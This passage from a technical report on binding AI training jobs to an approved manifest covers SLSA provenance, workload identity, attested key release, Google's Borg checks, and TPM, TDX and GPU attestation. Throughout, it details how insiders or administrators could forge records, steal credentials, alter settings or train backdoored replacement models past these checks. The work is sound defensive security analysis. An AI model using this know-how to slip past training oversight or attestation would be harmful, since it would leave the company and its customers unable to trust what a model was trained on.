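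The provenance records which network destinations the job was allowed to reach, not the traffic it sent. Showing that the job reached only those destinations would take firewall logs. The example manifest omits the GPU driver, which would probably be an internal parameter. SLSA doesn't require verifiers to check internal parameters, so approvers who care about the driver have to add that check themselves.

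### What the record may leave out

SLSA has stricter rules for external parameters than for dependencies. At Build level 3, the highest level, the external parameters must be complete, meaning that an outsider has no other way to influence the build. The list of dependencies only has to be "best effort" at every level. In SLSA's example, a build script downloads and runs `foo.sh`, which downloads `bar.tar.gz`. The provenance should list both, but a record that omits `bar.tar.gz` can still meet level 3.

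The platform writes the provenance from outside the build, so it can record what the user submitted but may miss some later downloads. A training job that runs `pip install` at startup could therefore have valid SLSA level 3 provenance that doesn't list the installed package.

The rule also affects the dataset and the checkpoint. For example, if an engineer submits the weak manifest's `support-chats/latest`, that name is the external parameter, and the platform may omit the digest of the data it resolved to from the recorded dependencies. If the engineer submits `sha256:03bd…c7a2` instead, the digest is the external parameter, and level 3 requires the platform to record it.

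SLSA's first draft had a fourth level that required builds to be reproducible, fix and list all their dependencies, and use no undeclared ones. The published versions dropped that level, but the project lists its requirements as possible parts of a future Build level 4. A strong manifest and a blocked network would come close to meeting these requirements, except for reproducibility.

### How hard the record is to forge

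SLSA's *Build* track grades provenance by how much effort it takes to fake. Here is what each level would mean for a training job:

| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging | Example in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing to forge | An engineer trains on a workstation and keeps no record |
| 1 | Provenance exists | "Trivial" | The training script writes an unsigned record next to the checkpoint |
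| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy | The cluster signs the record, but a clever job might reach the key |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Takes a vulnerability beyond most attackers | A separate service writes and signs the record, out of the job's reach |

Several of the level 3 rules address problems that training teams have already had. Each build must run in a fresh environment, which would discard leftovers such as the altered PyTorch files that Tian's former colleagues describe, unless someone had changed the image itself or could still access the running container. A platform must not let anyone influence a build remotely unless the provenance records that influence as an external parameter, so an unrecorded shell in the container breaks the rule, as does a Ray cluster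 that accepts unrecorded tasks. Using a cache must not change the output. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run would have broken this rule, because it trained on old cached data after the team had corrected the preprocessing code.

The output digest is an exception, because even level 3 allows the build to report it. An altered training program could therefore report the digest of a model it did not produce. Having the platform hash the output folder helps only a little, because the program could copy that model into the folder first.

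SLSA levels apply to one build at a time. An image with level 3 provenance may contain a library with none, and a training run at level 3 may start from a checkpoint that someone trained on a laptop. A company that wants to verify the whole chain also has to check the provenance of each input.

### Review of the source code

Build provenance can show that an image came from a certain commit, but not whether anyone reviewed that commit. SLSA versions 1.0 and 1.1 had no track covering review. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source track (SLSA, 2025).

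SLSA's *Source* track has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system. Level 2 adds signed evidence of who changed what and a history that nobody can rewrite. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

The author counts as one of the two, so an engineer who changes the training program needs only one colleague's approval. The example manifest, by contrast, requires signatures from two leads other than the engineer. The review has to cover the final version, so an engineer who changes the code after approval needs another review. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. An organisation may exempt trusted bots, and SLSA gives Dependabot, which updates dependencies automatically, as an example. A new version of a library could therefore enter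 the training image at level 4 without human review.

The company could keep the manifest in the same repository and treat the merge as the approval. The two leads would see which lines had changed since the last job. The system must show reviewers the changes to plain-text files, but a readable view of changes to other files is only recommended. For a new dataset, the reviewers might see one 64-character digest replacing another.

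A company that adopts SLSA's Source Track makes no claims about earlier commits, so a training program with five years of history can reach level 4 without anyone reviewing the existing code.

### One run that passes and one that fails

Suppose the job runs twice under the same manifest, both times without interruption. Run A starts normally. For run B, an engineer bypasses the launcher and uses a script that combines the settings layers again. By then, the colleague's edit to `base.yaml` has turned off the removal of personal data.

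Before accepting either model, a verifier looks up the key that signed the provenance in a list of trusted builders. It confirms that the subject matches the digest of the model file. Then it compares the parameters with the manifest:

| Item | Expected | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer and builder | Training service, approved-jobs mode | Match | Match |
| Digest of the model file | Same as the subject | Match | Match |
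| Build type | `fine-tune/v1` | Match | Match |
| Manifest | `c3f8…72d0` | `c3f8…72d0` | `c3f8…72d0` |
| Image | `7c1e…b09d` | `7c1e…b09d` | `7c1e…b09d` |
| Settings | `e48a…5f13` | `e48a…5f13` | `90b2…c6d1` |
| Dataset | `03bd…c7a2` | `03bd…c7a2` | `03bd…c7a2` |
| Starting checkpoint | `d95f…2e60` | `d95f…2e60` | `d95f…2e60` |
| Start time | By 11 December, 18:00 UTC | 10 December, 09:14 | 10 December, 09:20 |
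| Result | | Accept | Reject |

Run B's record has a valid signature and accurate contents, but the verifier rejects the model because the record describes a run that nobody approved.

A verifier also has to check for parameters the manifest doesn't mention. Suppose a third run matches every row, but its provenance has an extra external parameter that mounts `/home/team/src` over `/app`. A program that checks only the expected fields would accept a model trained by unapproved code. SLSA therefore advises verifiers to reject any external parameter they don't recognise. A parameter may have a range of allowed values if all of them are safe, which would accommodate the approved ranges for the learning rate and gradient clipping.

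The "approved-jobs mode" in the table reflects another SLSA rule. If a platform has modes with different security, each needs its own builder identifier. A cluster that lets researchers open shells in their experiments has to give those runs a different identifier from locked-down jobs, or a model from an experiment could be mistaken for one from a locked-down job.

### Checking before launch and after the run

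Provenance for a model can be produced only once the model exists. Before launch, the cluster can compare the submitted job with the manifest and verify provenance for the inputs, such as whether the build server produced the image from a reviewed commit and whether an approved preprocessing job produced the dataset. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg applies this kind of check to software inside the company. After the run, a verifier can compare the finished model's provenance with the manifest, as in the table.

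A mismatch does less damage if the company catches it before launch. If the cluster had compared run B's settings then, the company would have lost a few minutes. If the company finds the mismatch after launch, it wastes up to 1,536 GPU-hours and is left with a model trained on customers' names and addresses.

A check before launch can't detect later changes, so the company should run the same comparison program at each restart and again before release.

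Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate that checks inputs. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the checkpoint rather than rejecting it, and records what is missing so that someone can convert the file or obtain a signature. This is useful because blocking everything without provenance would stop most work at a company that uses many public models.

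The plan is to test the gate on a re-creation of the PyTorch dependency attack, on malicious files collected from Hugging Face and on models with backdoors. The proposed measure of coverage is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. This measure could make the gate look better than it is, because a rule that quarantines every unsigned file will fire on nearly every attack and on many harmless files too. The planned count of false alarms on clean files will therefore matter as much as the coverage.

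### A platform that records every run

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform, built at Ghent University and imec, that produces such records automatically. Users submit a model, a dataset and parameters. The platform trains the model in its own containers, hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto link and generates a signed AI bill of materials, an inventory of what went into the model. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the result.

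The researchers ran it on a single computer with an RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. Generating the record took about the same time however long the training lasted:

| Passes over the data | Training time | Time to generate the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.1 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 10 | 23.9 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 25 | 58.5 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| 50 | 114.7 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
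| 100 | 230.8 seconds | 0.38 seconds |

The overhead fell from about 3% of total time for the shortest run to less than 0.2% for the longest. Hashing takes longer for bigger files, but one processor core could hash even the example job's 96-gigabyte checkpoint in about 48 seconds, so overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The platform's restrictions are a bigger problem. Users can't supply their own training scripts, and the platform offers only classification (sorting items into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), using the TensorFlow library. The designers imposed these limits because a user who could run arbitrary code on the workers might falsify the record. They describe the platform as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. An AI company whose engineers change the training code every week could not use it in its current form. The company would have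 to let the job run new code while keeping the recorder out of that code's reach, as SLSA level 3 requires.

The threat review lists countermeasures and remaining weaknesses but gives no detection rates. A poisoned dataset in the correct format passes because the platform doesn't evaluate the data's content. A job that escapes its container could corrupt the process. The platform scans its worker images with Trivy, so a compromise of Trivy like the one in March 2026 could give attackers a way in.

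Every record on the platform is signed with the same key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any user's model. The researchers suggest a separate key for each organisation or project, kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key without revealing it.

### Who can falsify the record

Whoever controls the training service can make it sign a false record. At Build level 3, the training job itself can't do this unless it exploits a serious flaw in the platform. According to SLSA, administrators of a build platform can run any code on it, read and change its network traffic, use its signing keys and log in to running builds. Level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious administrator, and SLSA leaves each verifier to decide which platforms to trust.

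An attacker who copies the signing key can produce records for runs that never happened, without accessing the cluster. Keeping the key in a hardware security module prevents copying, but the module will still sign whatever the service sends it. Torres-Arias and colleagues include this threat, describing an attacker who asks such a module to sign a malicious package.

A public signing log like Sigstore's won't expose a false record that an administrator creates through the normal service during a real run, because its log entry looks like any other. For companies that don't want to reveal when they train models, SLSA suggests a time-stamping service instead of a public log.

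An attacker could also leave the provenance alone and change what the verifier expects. In an example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an attacker edits a configuration file so that the verifier accepts software from a malicious repository as well as the official one. The remedy is to require two people to approve any change to the expected values. For training, the verifier should check the approvers' signatures on the manifest every time rather than rely on a copy in a database. The list of approvers needs the same protection, since adding a name to it is easier than forging a signature.

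These records are therefore most useful against people who can submit jobs but don't run the platform, a group that includes most engineers and researchers. In the invented company, the infrastructure lead is one of the two approvers and probably also manages the cluster, so one person could approve a job, change what it runs and have the service sign a record that matches the manifest. A different team could run the recording service, but that team would then have the same power over the records. Vandendriessche and colleagues imagine a platform backed by a government consumer protection agency, though a company that used it would have to hand over its data and weights. A research system called Atlas instead records the run inside a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software.

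## Can data and weights be released only to the approved job?

Provenance can reveal a mismatch with the manifest, but usually only after the model exists. A company can also prevent an unapproved job from training by encrypting the inputs it needs, which for the example job are the customer chats and the weights of `base-8b`. A key service then releases the decryption keys only to a job that matches the manifest. An altered job may still start, but it can't decrypt the inputs.

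### Credentials that belong to a job

On many research clusters, a key service couldn't distinguish the approved job from any other job by the same person. In the Slurm scheduler, a queued job runs with the permissions of the user who submitted it, according to SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*. An engineer with permission to read the chats can therefore read them from any script.

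Workload identity means giving a running job its own credentials. A service issues them based on facts about the job, such as the image it started from and the machine it runs on. Storage and key services check these credentials instead of a person's password. The credentials expire quickly, and the issuing service replaces them while the job runs.

SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is an open-source program that issues them. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://company.example/train/support-8b`, and the job receives it in a certificate or a token. A certificate comes with a private key that the job uses to prove the certificate is its own, whereas anyone who holds a token can use it. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) therefore recommends certificates wherever possible, and gives one hour as the default lifetime of credentials.

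### How SPIRE inspects a process

An administrator first registers a rule on a central SPIRE server. The rule pairs an identity with the properties a job must have to receive it. In Vega's example, a payments service gets its identity only if it runs on a machine in a certain security group, in the `payments` area of a Kubernetes cluster, under the service account `pay-svc` (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person), and from an image with a certain ID.

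Each worker machine runs a SPIRE agent, which does the inspecting. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the steps, which for the example job would be:

1. The agent proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider or a key in a security chip.
2. The server sends the agent the rules that apply to that machine and signs credentials for the jobs that may run there. The agent keeps them in its cache.
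3. The training program requests its credentials from the agent, without presenting a password.
4. The agent asks the Linux kernel which process made the request. It then asks the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on the machine, for details such as the service account.
5. The agent compares these properties with the rules and returns the matching credentials.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists plug-ins that read properties from Unix, Docker, Kubernetes and Slurm. The Kubernetes plug-in can also check Sigstore image signatures, though an administrator can exempt images from the check, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

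A company that wants to match the approved digest has to confirm that the property it uses contains a digest. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, a SPIRE maintainer reproduced a user's finding that the Docker property `image_id` held the image's name, so a rule based on it would have accepted any image with that name. Similarly, SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor*, which documents another workload-identity product, warns that one of that product's image properties contains only a tag.

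### What SPIRE takes on trust

The agent relies on the kernel and kubelet of its machine, so an administrator of that machine can feed it false information. According to Vega, the Kubernetes set-up of the time verified the kubelet's identity only if an administrator turned the check on. The cache contains the credentials of every job that may run on the machine, so someone who takes over one worker can also steal credentials for jobs that haven't started there. The company can limit the damage by registering the training job for only a few machines.

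The central server matters even more, because an attacker who gets into its database could register their own job under the approved identity. SPIRE also lets an administrator name trusted delegates, which are programs that fetch credentials for other jobs. In one mode, the agent accepts the delegate's description of the other job without further checks, so the delegate can impersonate any job in the agent's scope.

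Even an uncompromised agent identifies only the image a container started from, so it keeps issuing credentials after someone edits the container's files or mounts a folder over them.

### A key for the approved job

A company that doesn't want to trust its machines' administrators needs evidence from a source they can't alter. Cloud providers offer this through trusted execution environments, whose hardware signs a report of the software it loaded. Google Cloud's version is Confidential Space, a locked-down virtual machine that runs a single container.

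Suppose the company could run the fine-tuning job there. Before approval, a program encrypts the 240 files of chats and stores the decryption key in a key service. After the two leads sign the manifest, another program turns it into conditions for releasing the key. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the conditions a data owner can set. For the example job, the main ones might be, slightly simplified:

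```
support_attributes   contains "STABLE"
image_digest         == "sha256:7c1e…b09d"
cmd_override         == ["python", "/app/train.py",
                         "--settings", "/run/settings.json"]
env                  == {"SETTINGS_SHA256":   "e48a…5f13",
                         "DATASET_SHA256":    "03bd…c7a2",
                         "CHECKPOINT_SHA256": "d95f…2e60"}
service account      == support-training
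```

The first line requires a supported production version of Confidential Space, because the debug version has weaker protections. The second and third lines fix the image and the start command. The environment variables cover the settings file, the dataset and the checkpoint. The key service never reads these files. The launcher, whose code the image digest fixes, checks them against the variables. If an insider changes a variable to match a different file, the job no longer meets the fourth condition.

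When the job starts, the virtual machine sends its signed report to a remote attestation service. The service checks the report and returns a short-lived token that lists the image digest, the start command and the other properties. The job presents the token to Google Cloud's identity service, which compares it with the conditions and, if they all match, returns credentials for the key service. The job then fetches the key and decrypts the chats.

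Amazon's cloud has a similar mechanism for Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments for processing sensitive data. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* shows a key policy that permits decryption only if the image digest in the enclave's signed report equals a given value. That digest is SHA-384, so it would not match the SHA-256 digest in the example manifest, and the approvers would have to sign both digests. AWS has since extended these conditions to ordinary virtual machines through NitroTPM.

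If any statement in such a policy allows use of the key without the evidence condition, anyone covered by that statement could decrypt the data without an enclave. Prowler, a tool that looks for mistakes in cloud settings, treats this as a high-severity fault.

### What happens to an altered job

Google's tutorial *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* shows a model being withheld from an unapproved job. One company, Primus, owns an image-recognition model, and another, Secundus, runs it on its own pictures without getting a copy. Primus sets conditions on the container image's digest, the environment and Secundus's service account. With the approved container image, the job loads the model and writes its predictions to Secundus's storage. When Secundus substitutes its own container image, the virtual machine still starts, but the results file contains the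 error "The given credential is rejected by the attribute condition" instead of predictions.

In the tutorial, when Primus sets the condition, a script gets the approved digest by looking up the image's tag. As the Trivy attack showed, a tag can point to malware at that moment. A training company should instead copy the digest from the signed manifest.

The same mechanism would handle changes to the example job as follows:

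| Change after approval | Evidence the job presents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves `trainer:v4` to a new image, and the job uses the tag | Different image digest | No key |
| An engineer starts the job with a script that combines the settings again, as in run B | Different start command | No key |
| Someone edits the settings file | Matches | The launcher finds the wrong digest and stops |
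| Someone replaces the encrypted chats with poisoned ones | Matches | The launcher finds the wrong digest and stops |
| A machine fails and the cluster restarts the job from a saved checkpoint | Different checkpoint digest | No key until the company adds the new digest |
| The job starts a week after the manifest expires | Matches | The key service releases the key unless the company has removed the conditions |

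The fifth row would be inconvenient for long runs. The company could let the training service add each new checkpoint's digest to the conditions, but anyone who controls that service could add other digests. Alternatively, the launcher could accept any checkpoint that an earlier segment of the same run signed.

A condition can also cut off a job that nobody altered. If it requires the latest version of Confidential Space, each version qualifies for only about a month. If a job is still running after that, it fails when it next has to renew its token, so a run as long as Llama 3's 54 days would lose access partway through. Google Cloud recommends requiring the `STABLE` label instead, which a version keeps for about six months, though Google Cloud may remove it early if someone finds a critical vulnerability.

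The example job couldn't currently use Confidential Space, because the service supports evidence for only one GPU and the job needs 32. The key could be stored outside Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, the protected data doesn't have to be there either, and Intel can run the attestation service instead of Google.

The overview also separates three roles: the owners of the data, the author of the program, and the operator who runs it. The operator can have full administrative rights over the virtual machine's project and still be unable to read the data. In the invented company, the infrastructure lead could manage the cluster but not decrypt the chats, as long as somebody else sets the conditions on the key and the lead cannot edit them.

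Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* assumes that somebody reviewed the image before releasing data to it, and excludes attacks through the program's own third-party libraries from its scope. An approved image that contains a compromised library still gets the key.

### Google's check before a job gets its identity

Google has used a related check, Binary Authorization for Borg, on its own software. It decides whether a job on Borg, the system that runs jobs across Google's data centres, may run under a particular identity. When Google first described the check publicly in 2019, it presented it as a move from trusting an identity, and everyone who could use it, to trusting specific reviewed code.

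The fullest public description, which Google last updated in May 2024, covers the steps from an engineer's edit to a running job. Google keeps most of its source code in one central repository, and at least one engineer other than the author has to approve each change. Google doesn't always review every change that outside developers make to the open-source code it imports.

A locked-down build system then compiles the program and signs provenance for it, the kind of record that SLSA later standardised for outside users.

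The system packs the program into a container image, and an employee submits a job that names the image, arguments and settings. Each service has a policy for what may run under its identity. By default, the policy has three requirements:

- Google must be able to trace the image to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months even if the author never submitted the code to the main repository.
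- The code must come from a defined place in the repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
- The settings must go through the same review as code, so nobody can change an argument or a parameter alone.

Borg's central controller checks the job against the policy before it grants the job a certificate. Without the certificate, the job can't prove its identity to other services, so it can't read their data. The check applies even if the employee who submitted the job is otherwise authorised to run it. Policy changes also require review, which makes it harder for one administrator to widen the rules.

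After launch, a separate process checks running jobs against the current policy at least once a day. It finds jobs that started under an older policy or through an emergency override and notifies the service's owners, but it doesn't stop the jobs. A 48-hour training job that broke the rules could therefore finish before the owners act on the alert.

In an emergency, a Google employee can bypass the check by setting a flag and giving a reason. The system logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Google needs this override because an outage may affect millions of people. A training company could be stricter, since few customers suffer if a fine-tuning job waits until morning. It could let engineers restart jobs in an emergency but allow no override for the keys to customer data.

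Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that Borg launches more than 4 billion containers a week, so automatic policy checks can handle far more launches than any AI company has training runs. They write that Google at first only monitored for violations, and its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually blocks violations almost from the start.

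Google's default policy lets a service run any reviewed version from the right part of the repository, which is convenient for software that changes every week. The example manifest is narrower because the approvers of a training run want to allow only one version, with one settings file and one dataset.

### The exception for machine learning

Google's description makes an exception for a few kinds of work that "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment", such as iterative development of machine-learning code and high-frequency data analysis. For these, Google uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review". The description doesn't name the controls, and Lees and Chuvakin's article doesn't mention machine learning.

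The exception is understandable, because a researcher may try twenty versions of a training program in a day, and approving each one would take up most of a colleague's time. But the exception covers the work a manifest is meant to control, which makes Google's system weaker evidence that a company can bind training jobs to approved code. Google has shown that it can bind services such as Search to approved code, but code for those services goes through review anyway.

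The description also includes two possible substitutes, although Google doesn't connect them to machine learning. Jobs without access to sensitive data can run with fewer controls. A policy can also require only that the code be traceable, so an unreviewed program can run, but investigators can read its source for 18 months. Neither would stop a researcher with access to sensitive data from training a model on it in a harmful way, though the second would help establish what the researcher did.

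The invented company could require approval only for jobs that use real customer data. Researchers would develop the training program on synthetic chats without approval. Once it worked, they would freeze it in an image and ask the leads to sign a manifest. A job could get the key to the real chats only after the leads signed. Google Cloud suggests a similar sequence for Confidential Space, with testing on mock data before the owners approve the final program. Researchers could not look at real chats while debugging, which is a serious drawback when the bug is in the data.

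### Where locked data doesn't help

**Several jobs may share an identity.** Google allows this on Borg, and it is common on Kubernetes, where a team may use one service account for everything. If the support team runs its evaluations under `support-training`, and the storage service checks only the identity, an evaluation script can read the training chats. The company can create a separate identity for each approved run, for example by putting the manifest's digest in the name (`spiffe://company.example/train/c3f8…72d0`). It should delete the rule for that identity when the run ends or the manifest expires.

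An engineer with a shell in the container can copy the job's certificate and private key, then use them from another machine until they expire. An hour is enough time to steal a large dataset. If a million chats take up 4 gigabytes, they would download in four seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. Confidential Space blocks this route by disabling remote logins.

Leaking a decryption key is worse than leaking a certificate because the key keeps working until someone re-encrypts the data with a new key. A company can encrypt the dataset with a new key for each run, or keep the key on a storage server that sends the job decrypted records. The second option requires trusting the server's administrators.

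When the key service is outside Google's cloud, it can send the job a one-time number. The attestation service includes this number in the signed token to show that the token is fresh. Google Cloud also warns that, because the number isn't tied to the connection between the key service and the job, an attacker can intercept the exchange if that connection is unencrypted.

**An approved job may read data that nobody meant it to use.** Suppose the job's identity has permission to read the whole `support-chats` store, which also contains complaints with medical details. The launcher checks the approved dataset but doesn't stop the training program from opening other files. If the approvers missed a line of code that opens them, the job's credentials will allow it. SPIFFE only identifies the job, and Vega states that deciding what it may read is outside the project's scope. A separate key for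 each version of each dataset would confine the job to the 240 approved files, but it wouldn't control what the program does with them, such as writing customers' names into its logs.

Encryption also doesn't show that the data is good. Google Cloud warns that the owner of an encrypted dataset can put poisoned or skewed records in it.

**Some training jobs don't need restricted data or weights.** An engineer can download an open model and a public dataset and train a backdoored replacement for the support assistant, and withholding the company's chats won't prevent it. The company can still have its GPU cluster reject large jobs without a manifest, and it can control what leaves the cluster. If only an approved job's identity can write to `support-8b/run-0412` or sign a model for release, the engineer's model can't reach customers through the normal process, provided the servers that run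 the assistant refuse unsigned models. These controls don't stop the engineer from training a model on rented machines and publishing it elsewhere.

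## What does hardware attestation prove about the job that ran?

The key service releases the key that decrypts the customers' chats only when a report from the job's hardware meets its conditions. Producing and checking such a report is called hardware attestation. The report is evidence of what software a machine loaded, and it is signed with a key rooted in a chip. People who run the cluster can make the training service sign a false record, but they can't easily extract a key from a processor. The chip measures only part of a training job, so software on the machine has to supply the rest of the evidence.

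### Measured boot on an ordinary server

Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a set of registers that each hold one digest. In measured boot, each program that helps start the server hashes the next one before running it, beginning with the motherboard's firmware and ending with the kernel. The digests go to the TPM, which combines each one with the current value of a register:

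new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

Software can add to a boot register but can't set it to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. A modified kernel can still run under measured boot, but the boot loader records its digest before giving it control, which leaves evidence of the change.

A verifier (the person or program that compares the evidence with the approved manifest) sends the server a random number called a challenge. The TPM signs the challenge together with the registers, so the server can't reuse a report from before the attack. The verifier then compares the registers with reference values, the digests it expects to see. NVIDIA publishes these values for each software and firmware release, but only for registers that are the same on every machine (*TPM Reference Measurements*). For the others, the server can send a log of the individual digests. The verifier recomputes the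 register from the log to confirm that the log is complete, then checks each entry.

Linux can continue the record after the kernel starts. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files when programs use them, and adds the digests to a log and a TPM register. The standard policy covers programs, shared libraries, kernel modules and any file that the root account reads. If an ordinary user account runs `python /app/train.py`, the log contains the digest of `python` but may not contain that of `train.py`. The company can solve this instance of the interpreter problem with a policy that covers every file in `/app`. With such a policy, the altered PyTorch code that Tian's former colleagues describe would have appeared in the log under an unfamiliar digest.

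Another Linux feature, dm-verity, prevents changes instead of logging them. It puts a Merkle tree over a read-only disk, and the kernel checks each block it reads against the root digest. If the root digest is among the kernel's start-up options, measured boot covers the digest too.

None of this protects the memory of a running program. IMA hashes a file when it is opened, so an administrator could attach a debugger to the training program and change its weights without adding anything to the log. The administrator could also read the chats from memory after the job decrypted them.

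### Confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine runs inside a trusted execution environment, which Intel provides through Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD through SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents the host, including its administrators, from reading or changing it. The host still starts the virtual machine and chooses what goes into it, so outside parties should check the attestation evidence before trusting the virtual machine.

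With TDX, that evidence comes from three places. The first is a launch measurement, a digest of the virtual machine's initial contents, which are usually its firmware. An Intel program called the TDX module computes this digest while the host loads those contents, and the digest doesn't change afterward. The *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft for the IETF, the internet's standards body, lists it alongside a digest of the TDX module itself.

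The virtual machine also has four run-time registers that work like those of a TPM. By convention, its firmware and boot loader use the first three for the virtual hardware, the kernel and the kernel's start-up options, and leave the fourth for applications. Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, documents how its software adds the digests of an application's configuration and other components to the fourth register one at a time. The launcher for the example job could add the training image's digest to that register before starting the image.

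Software inside the virtual machine can also supply 64 bytes, called report data, which the processor includes in the report without interpreting.

According to Intel, the virtual machine requests the report from the processor and sends it through the host's software to a quoting enclave, a small isolated Intel program on the same host. The processor attaches a code to the report, which the enclave checks to confirm that the report came from this host and that the host's software didn't alter it. The enclave then signs the report with a key that Intel vouches for. The signed report is called a quote.

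### A quote for the example job

The example job uses four machines, but suppose for now that it runs on one. The launcher receives a challenge from the verifier before training starts. When training ends, it writes a short record:

```
operation            fine-tune/v1
manifest             c3f8…72d0
settings             e48a…5f13
dataset index        03bd…c7a2
starting checkpoint  d95f…2e60
finished model       4a6d…91ce
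GPU evidence         82bf…60da
```

Six digests of 32 bytes each would not fit into 64 bytes. The launcher therefore puts the challenge in the first half of the report data and the digest of the whole record in the second half. The quote might then look like this, slightly simplified:

```
TDX module               1d07…93ac
launch measurement       a85b…04e1   virtual firmware
run-time register 0      37ce…b812   virtual hardware
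run-time register 1      f914…2d6b   kernel
run-time register 2      60ad…c57f   kernel options, with the disk's root digest
run-time register 3      2be8…71a0   training image
report data, first half  5fa2…d8c4   challenge
report data, second half b60c…17f9   digest of the record
signature                made by the quoting enclave
```

The verifier receives the quote and the record, and makes these checks:

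1. The signature belongs to a genuine Intel processor, and its firmware and TDX module are recent enough.
2. The launch measurement and the four registers match the reference values.
3. The first half of the report data matches the challenge.
4. The digest of the record matches the second half.
5. Each line of the record matches the manifest. The finished model has no approved value, so the verifier compares its digest with that of the file the company wants to release.

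The fifth check depends on the second. The processor signs whatever 64 bytes the software provides, so a dishonest program in a genuine confidential virtual machine could report the approved dataset while training on another. The verifier can trust the record only if the registers identify the software that wrote it and someone has reviewed that software. If the virtual machine allows remote logins, an administrator can use its approved software to request a quote with false report data.

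Intel provides the reference values for its own components, but the company has to calculate the ones for its virtual machine image, and the approvers should sign them. The strong manifest needs an extra row for this image. The GPU driver, which the example manifest left out, is now inside the virtual machine, so that row covers it too.

The table shows how a few changes would affect the quote.

| Change | What the verifier sees |
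|---|---|
| The host starts the virtual machine with other firmware | A different launch measurement |
| Someone edits the GPU driver on the virtual machine's disk | A different root digest in register 2, or a read error that stops the job |
| The host starts a newer `trainer:v4` | A different register 3 |
| The job uses settings that keep personal data | `90b2…c6d1` in the record |
| The host sends last month's quote | The wrong challenge |
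| Someone uses a bug in a Python library to change the training program in memory | No difference |

Checking the quote later takes some preparation, because Intel's certificates, revocation lists and data on which versions are current expire 30 days after download. A company that expects an audit in a year should save the files it used to check the quote, with a time stamp showing when it checked. Intel also requires a platform to be registered again if a processor is added or replaced, so a server repair between two segments of a run can delay the next quote.

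### Evidence from the GPUs

A TDX quote covers the processor and the virtual machine, but GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from most of its memory, and data travelling between the GPU and the virtual machine is encrypted. Blackwell machines also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

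*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) traces how the H100 proves its state. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU. A verifier inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA. It replaces the last, the root certificate, with its own copy so that a compromised driver can't supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others. Then it requests a signed report with 64 records, each containing the digest of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for the reported versions and compares them with the records. If they match, the user can allow the GPU to start work.

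These records describe the GPU's firmware and settings. Only the virtual machine's evidence covers the training program and data. The name "driver measurement" is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports changing the kernel driver, loading it and still passing the check. A reply explains that the GPU signs only the firmware that the driver loads onto it, along with its built-in firmware and fuses. The user concluded that the virtual machine's measurements have to cover the driver, for example through IMA or dm-verity.

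An untampered GPU can also fail attestation. NVIDIA warns that an H100's measurements change when its technicians repair the GPU by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognise the new values and report a mismatch. A verifier that rejects every mismatch could therefore hold up a 32-GPU job because of one repaired GPU.

Much of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's patents and one of its presentations differ on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report. They also scanned the GPU's control registers from the host and found that 1,042 fields, 0.02% of the total, still returned values in confidential mode. They could not tell what most of those fields do.

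Intel runs a service that verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA and returns one signed result. According to Intel (2026), one request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in each of the example job's machines, so the whole job would need four requests, each with its own quote. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel returns no result, but customers can run the GPU check locally and depend on NVIDIA only for reference values and certificate status.

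Four valid results don't show that the four machines worked on the same job. During training, the machines constantly exchange gradients, the numbers each GPU uses to adjust the model's weights. A fifth, unapproved machine that joined the exchange could influence the model. To prevent this, each virtual machine could create a key pair when it starts, put the public key in its report data, and accept connections only from machines whose quotes it has checked. This would require a quote from every machine before training starts and another for the finished model.

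### PAL\*M's measurements of training

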